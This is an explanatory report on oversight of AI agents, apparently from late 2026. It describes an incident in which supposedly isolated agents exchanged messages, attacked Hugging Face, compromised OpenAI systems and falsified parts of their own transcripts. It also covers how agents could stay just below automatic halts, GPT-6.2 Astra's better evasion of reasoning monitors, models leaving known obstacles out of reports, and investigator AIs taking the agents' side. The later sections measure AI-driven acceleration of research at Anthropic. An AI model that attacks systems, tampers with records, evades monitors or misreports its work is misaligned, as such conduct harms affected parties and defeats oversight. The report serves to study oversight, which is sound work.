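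METR had about 1,300 full transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. Most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. If the average transcript has two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, reading one at 250 words a minute takes 100 hours. Reading all of them takes 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of one person's working time, and finishing within five working days would take more than 3,000 people. These transcripts cover only the agents known to have taken part, whom investigators could pick out from tens of thousands only afterwards.

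Of the three parts of oversight, seeing the agents' messages was the main obstacle here. The agents communicated in several places, and someone had to know where to look. People had time to stop the agents, since more than two days passed between the first message and the start of the attack. They would also have had little difficulty judging the messages unacceptable. Agents that are supposed to be isolated should exchange no messages at all, and these had sent over a thousand within the first few hours, so even a crude count would have been a clear reason to stop the test.

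Hugging Face could recognize the intrusion and block it without anyone having to understand the attack. The block was only part of the reason the attack ended, since many of the agents' runs had already ended on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and activity had dropped. Hugging Face could also block the agents only on its own systems, just as the New York exchange could slow trading in Accenture only on its own market. OpenAI reports that agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's systems between July 13 and 19.

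OpenAI later deactivated the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, encrypted it and blocked access even for its own researchers. This is a very reliable way to keep a model from doing further harm, and shows one advantage of supervising software. But it also meant that METR could not run experiments on the model to learn why it had behaved as it did.

### What six days of review could establish

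The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They had planned only two visits, but OpenAI invited them back because the first sets of data were incomplete.

They couldn't read 1,300 transcripts in that time, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, including experiments. Paying a person $50 an hour for the 100 hours estimated above would cost $5,000.

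This was enough to establish the scale of the incident, the order of events and which models took part. To check their data, the investigators also picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action in their transcripts that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Sampling worked well here because the question was simple and each answer was easy to confirm.

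Judgments about what the agents were doing, and why, were less reliable. One AI assistant left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that a purely human investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

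The AI assistants wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, so the investigators still had too much to read. At three minutes a page, a thousand pages take 50 hours, about a third of the time that three people have in six eight-hour days. The investigators spot-checked what they could and had to trust the assistants for the rest.

That trust was awkward because the assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR noticed that the model often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that it once failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. The investigators saw no specific sign that the model was lying to them, but couldn't rule that out. The investigation is a real example of the problem of similar supervisors, and using at least one model from another developer would have been a sensible precaution.

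The records weren't fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were obvious, small-scale tests, but it couldn't rule out more extensive or better hidden tampering.

METR and OpenAI agreed that the investigation would not cover several of the questions that matter most for oversight: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI also set the date range and could remove any nonpublic information from the published report, though METR wrote that nothing important had been removed without explanation. METR accepted no payment. It acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

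The trading regulators had more power. Knight's settlement with the SEC required the company to hire an independent consultant acceptable to the agency's staff and give that person access to its records and employees. Outside investigators of AI incidents could do more with similar powers, especially when a company has less reason to cooperate than OpenAI had in this case.

### What these cases can't settle

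In all three emergencies, people took far longer to explain the events than to end them.

| Case | From start to stop | What stopped it | From stop to published account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 crash (E-mini) | 13 minutes | Exchange software | 12 days for preliminary findings, nearly five months for the final report |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Knight's staff | 14 months, including legal proceedings |
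| Attack on Hugging Face | About two days | Hugging Face, after many agents had already stopped | Six weeks |

This is a good reason to set limits in advance, since people can't count on understanding a fast failure while it is happening. It is weaker evidence about how often such limits would succeed, because investigators rarely write about failures that a limit prevented. The E-mini's pause mechanism is a partial exception. CFTC and SEC staff noted that it had been triggered several times before 2010, including during the 2008 financial crisis, but nobody can know what would have happened on those days without it.

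The code review study covers ordinary work rather than a disaster, but only at one company and over a period too short for slow damage to appear. A stronger test would vary how many changes each reviewer receives, plant known faults in some of those changes and follow the code for several years.

Trading programs are also an easy test for automatic halts in one respect, because they do nothing to avoid being stopped. Knight's program would have stopped sending orders the moment someone disconnected it. A more capable agent might anticipate a limit and stay just below it, or move its work somewhere the limit doesn't apply. A halt that has worked many times on simple programs could still fail on such an agent.

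## Measurements and forecasts of AI-driven AI research

AI companies now use agents to write code, run experiments and help train new models. If copying and modifying digital minds speeds up AI research, these companies should notice it first. Most of the published evidence comes from the companies, but METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic in November 2026.

### The estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed

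METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work at the company, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

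The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

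The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the benchmark estimate. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The figure also depends on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the lower figure could be misleading.

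Scores for single models are also noisy. On the public version of the index, Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 134.3 points, with a range of about 130 to 139. The version released four months earlier scored 130.0, so the gain is slightly smaller than the margin of error on the newer score alone. A trend across many models is less noisy, but one company releases only a few important models a year.

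Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes further reasons METR gives for why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. On the other hand, progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks, and an average over the past year would understate that.

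### Whether the pace is still rising

Two assessments from September 2026 were more cautious. According to Zvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times but did not claim a doubling. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that the rate of progress had not kept rising.

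METR's report doesn't overturn either of them. Anthropic's later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 raised the estimate to 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 because it added data from newer, unreleased models, as Infobae explains. The three figures cover overlapping sets of models and all fall within METR's interval, so the rise between them may not reflect a real increase. The new data do add evidence that the faster pace has lasted. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change. The unreleased models make that reading harder to believe, at least for Anthropic.

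Naam's point is about whether the rate of progress keeps increasing, which a single doubling doesn't settle. If Anthropic continued at twice its old pace, in three years it would make six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubled again every year, it would make 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth. METR's data covers about one year, so it can't distinguish these paths, which are identical in the first year.

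A lasting doubling is also compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that feedback from AI was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration alone, because Anthropic's staff and computing power also grew. The company might slow down again if that growth stopped.

### How much of the speedup AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, which Brinsa describes as a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. We can't work out how much AI helps from this share unless we also know the total speedup. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI added 0.8, and the pace without it would be 1.2. If the pace has risen only to 1.3, AI added 0.24.

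METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. Other causes are harder to rule out. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the faster trend began. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

The interviews do suggest how AI could be speeding up the work. According to Brinsa, another researcher said that programming an idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone, and that with AI help they now try far more ideas. This reduces the work of finding improvements, but it helps only if the company has enough computing power for the extra experiments and can recognize the good results.

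Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity are much higher than METR's figure for the company. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

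An answer of 12 could be accurate even if the company moves only twice as fast. Suppose that steps AI doesn't shorten, such as waiting for training runs, take up 45% of a project's time. If everything else goes six times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.85. If everything else goes 12 times faster, the overall speedup is 2.02, so employees' productivity in their own tasks could double while the company's pace rose by only 9%.

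### The companies' own measures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents. It calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the eightfold rise in code still implies a large gain in output (Kwa 2026). Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and need a fixed amount of other work for every line. Even if coding took no time, they could produce only twice as much code, because the other work would fill all their time. An eightfold rise therefore means they now use more code for the same amount of other work, presumably because the extra code is worth something. Under several standard economic models, he finds that coding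 agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output.

This depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. According to The Decoder, Anthropic admitted that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025. A reader of Kwa's note objected that code that is easier to produce lets a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His argument gives good reason to think that at least some of the extra code is useful, but it doesn't strongly support a particular number.

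The earlier estimate of a fourfold gain in productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues considered too high, came from a survey of 130 employees in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one reading of the claim, that all AI assistance is as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast, including in their thinking and meetings. The article describes a gain that large as very unlikely. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt put the true increase in labor productivity at around 1.6 times.

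Better evidence is hard to get. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions. A controlled trial that allows AI on some tasks and forbids it on others would avoid some of these problems. But METR (2026) found that developers in its own trial chose which tasks to include partly by how much they would dislike doing them without AI. A trial that leaves out the tasks where AI helps most will probably understate AI's value. METR suggests shorter, more intense experiments with higher pay.

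Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to speed up the program. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A 52-fold speedup is possible only if the parts left unimproved took less than 2% of the original running time, so the starting program must have been quite inefficient. Engineers have probably already removed most such waste from the systems that train Anthropic's largest models. The models became much better at this one kind of improvement, but Anthropic's research did not become 52 times faster.

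Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the result may partly reflect how generously Claude rates itself. The share also doesn't translate directly into speed. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research and development would go only 1.35 times as fast. But most of the gain METR describes comes from AI assisting people with work they still lead, which the index would miss.

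OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. This fits OpenAI's definition if people were mostly correcting the agents' course, but those corrections still take up researchers' time.

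### More copies, faster work or easier modification

A company can get more research from digital minds by running more copies, making each one work faster, or finding improvements that are easier to make. These affect supervisors differently, but the published measures mostly combine them.

| Measure | Reported result | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AECI scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate | More copies, faster work, easier modification, or causes unrelated to AI |
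| Code merged per engineer | 8 times as much | More copies or faster coding, and possibly longer programs |
| Employees' estimates of their productivity | 4 times in March, about 12 in October | Mostly faster work, including help from several copies at once |
| Training-code task | From about 3 to 52 times the original speed | Greater skill at modifying software |
| R&D Automation Index | From under 1% to 26% of the work | Agents able to lead a wider range of tasks |

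The training-code task comes closest to measuring ease of modification. But in that task the model improves a program that trains AI, which does not require editing the weights of an existing mind or predicting the side effects. The fine-tuning experiments concern that harder problem, and none of the company figures show that it has become easier.

A company could run experiments to separate the effects of copying, speed and ease of modification. It could give similar research teams the same model but different numbers of copies, then keep the number fixed and vary how quickly the model responds. To measure ease of modification, it could record how long each proposed improvement takes to go from first idea to trained and tested model, and how often it causes unexpected harm. METR saw data on Anthropic's spending on agents and the efficiency of its algorithms, which might help, but Anthropic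 did not allow it to publish most of the details.

### Thresholds for self-improvement

Companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and that the related model GPT-6.2 Sol does not. Astra is the first model at this level that OpenAI has released outside the company.

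OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against what the researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI may have revised the wording since. The next level, Critical, requires fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be models improving by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model can therefore be High without being able to improve itself independently.

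The same card reports that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both new models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI says it has strengthened its monitoring and safeguards, but its most useful research assistant is harder to supervise in these respects.

There is a dispute over whether AI has already doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. The company's public risk report in August said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) notes that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were too easy to show further gains. According to Brinsa, the report's private version gave a central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and described a speedup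 above two as plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appears to have been crossed.

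If stronger safeguards are triggered by a twofold speedup, nobody can measure the speedup well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a developer could honestly claim to be on either side of the threshold. It would be safer to apply the safeguards once a doubling is within the plausible range, because by the time it is proven, the speedup will be well past the threshold.

Reviewers also need time. METR published its verdict on the July 15 models 16 weeks after that date. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three further unreleased models between July and October, known to METR as Models 2, 3 and 4. At least one of them, and probably two, finished training while METR was still working on its assessment. Reviewers who need six months to learn a version's habits face the same problem, and it arose here even though Anthropic cooperated with METR.

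### Forecasts and their conditions

Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecast | When made | Event | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd | November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | Mid-2027, and plausibly nearly all of it by the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | Reaffirmed in September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
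| More than 20 researchers | September 28, 2026 | AI can automate research projects lasting months | Mid-2028, on some tentative extrapolations |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | April and May 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Todd's forecast, which Zvi quotes, extends the trend in Anthropic's automation data. The two data points, from February and August 2026, fit both steady growth and an S-shaped curve. If growth is steady, at 25 percentage points every six months, the share of work that Claude leads will reach 51% in February 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve, with the odds that Claude leads a given piece of work multiplying at a constant rate, the share will reach about 92% by then. Either projection could fail if the remaining work is harder to automate than what Claude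 leads now.

The September 28 paper, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, is more cautious about its date. Exame, a Brazilian magazine, reported the extrapolation to mid-2028. Such forecasts usually rely on the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated in its April 2026 update that this length doubles every four to four and a half months. Going from eight-hour tasks to 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work, takes six doublings, which is 24 to 27 months at that rate. If each doubling took seven months, it would take three and a half years.

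This method assumes that success on tasks with clear answers carries over to research projects, where people often have to decide what the question is. The growing cost of running agents for longer or a shortage of tests that last for months could also slow the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question is much more demanding. Panelists had to consider whether AI would surpass the top tenth of professionals in fields unrelated to AI research, and whether most panelists would agree that it had. The median panelist gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. The median date if it does happen by then was 2050, which implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. A person could hold this view and still expect AI to automate most AI research before 2030. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

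OpenAI's date is a target, and a company can set a target to motivate staff or attract investors even if it doesn't think meeting it is the most likely outcome. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" toward the target.

These forecasts estimate when certain abilities will arrive, not how long the transition to superintelligence would take after that, so they don't directly address the speed of takeoff. An early date for automated research is compatible with a slow takeoff if each further improvement takes much more work. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but reaching it would not settle how much each improved system helps to build the next. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several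 times during the assessment. Its finding is therefore weak support for a forecast even one year ahead.

### What outsiders can learn from these figures

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the deletions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because if publishing the causes of a speedup spreads it, giving the public full evidence of the danger would increase that danger.

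Companies can have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much their AI research is speeding up. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research is accelerating. But a company that says it has crossed a danger threshold may face new costs and closer scrutiny. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version of the August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

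Forecasters have also erred by being too cautious. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These errors are a reason to take short timelines seriously, but a few surprises at one company don't show that the most extreme forecasts are right.

Self-reported figures are most useful when a company keeps the same definition and publishes every result, because a constant bias then distorts the trend less. But a trend in automation or code doesn't measure how much faster the models improve. Anthropic showed METR its forecasts for a future model's scores. If it gave such forecasts to an outside body before each training run and published them with the results, the public could check whether the company understands its own rate of progress without the company having to explain how it made that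 progress.
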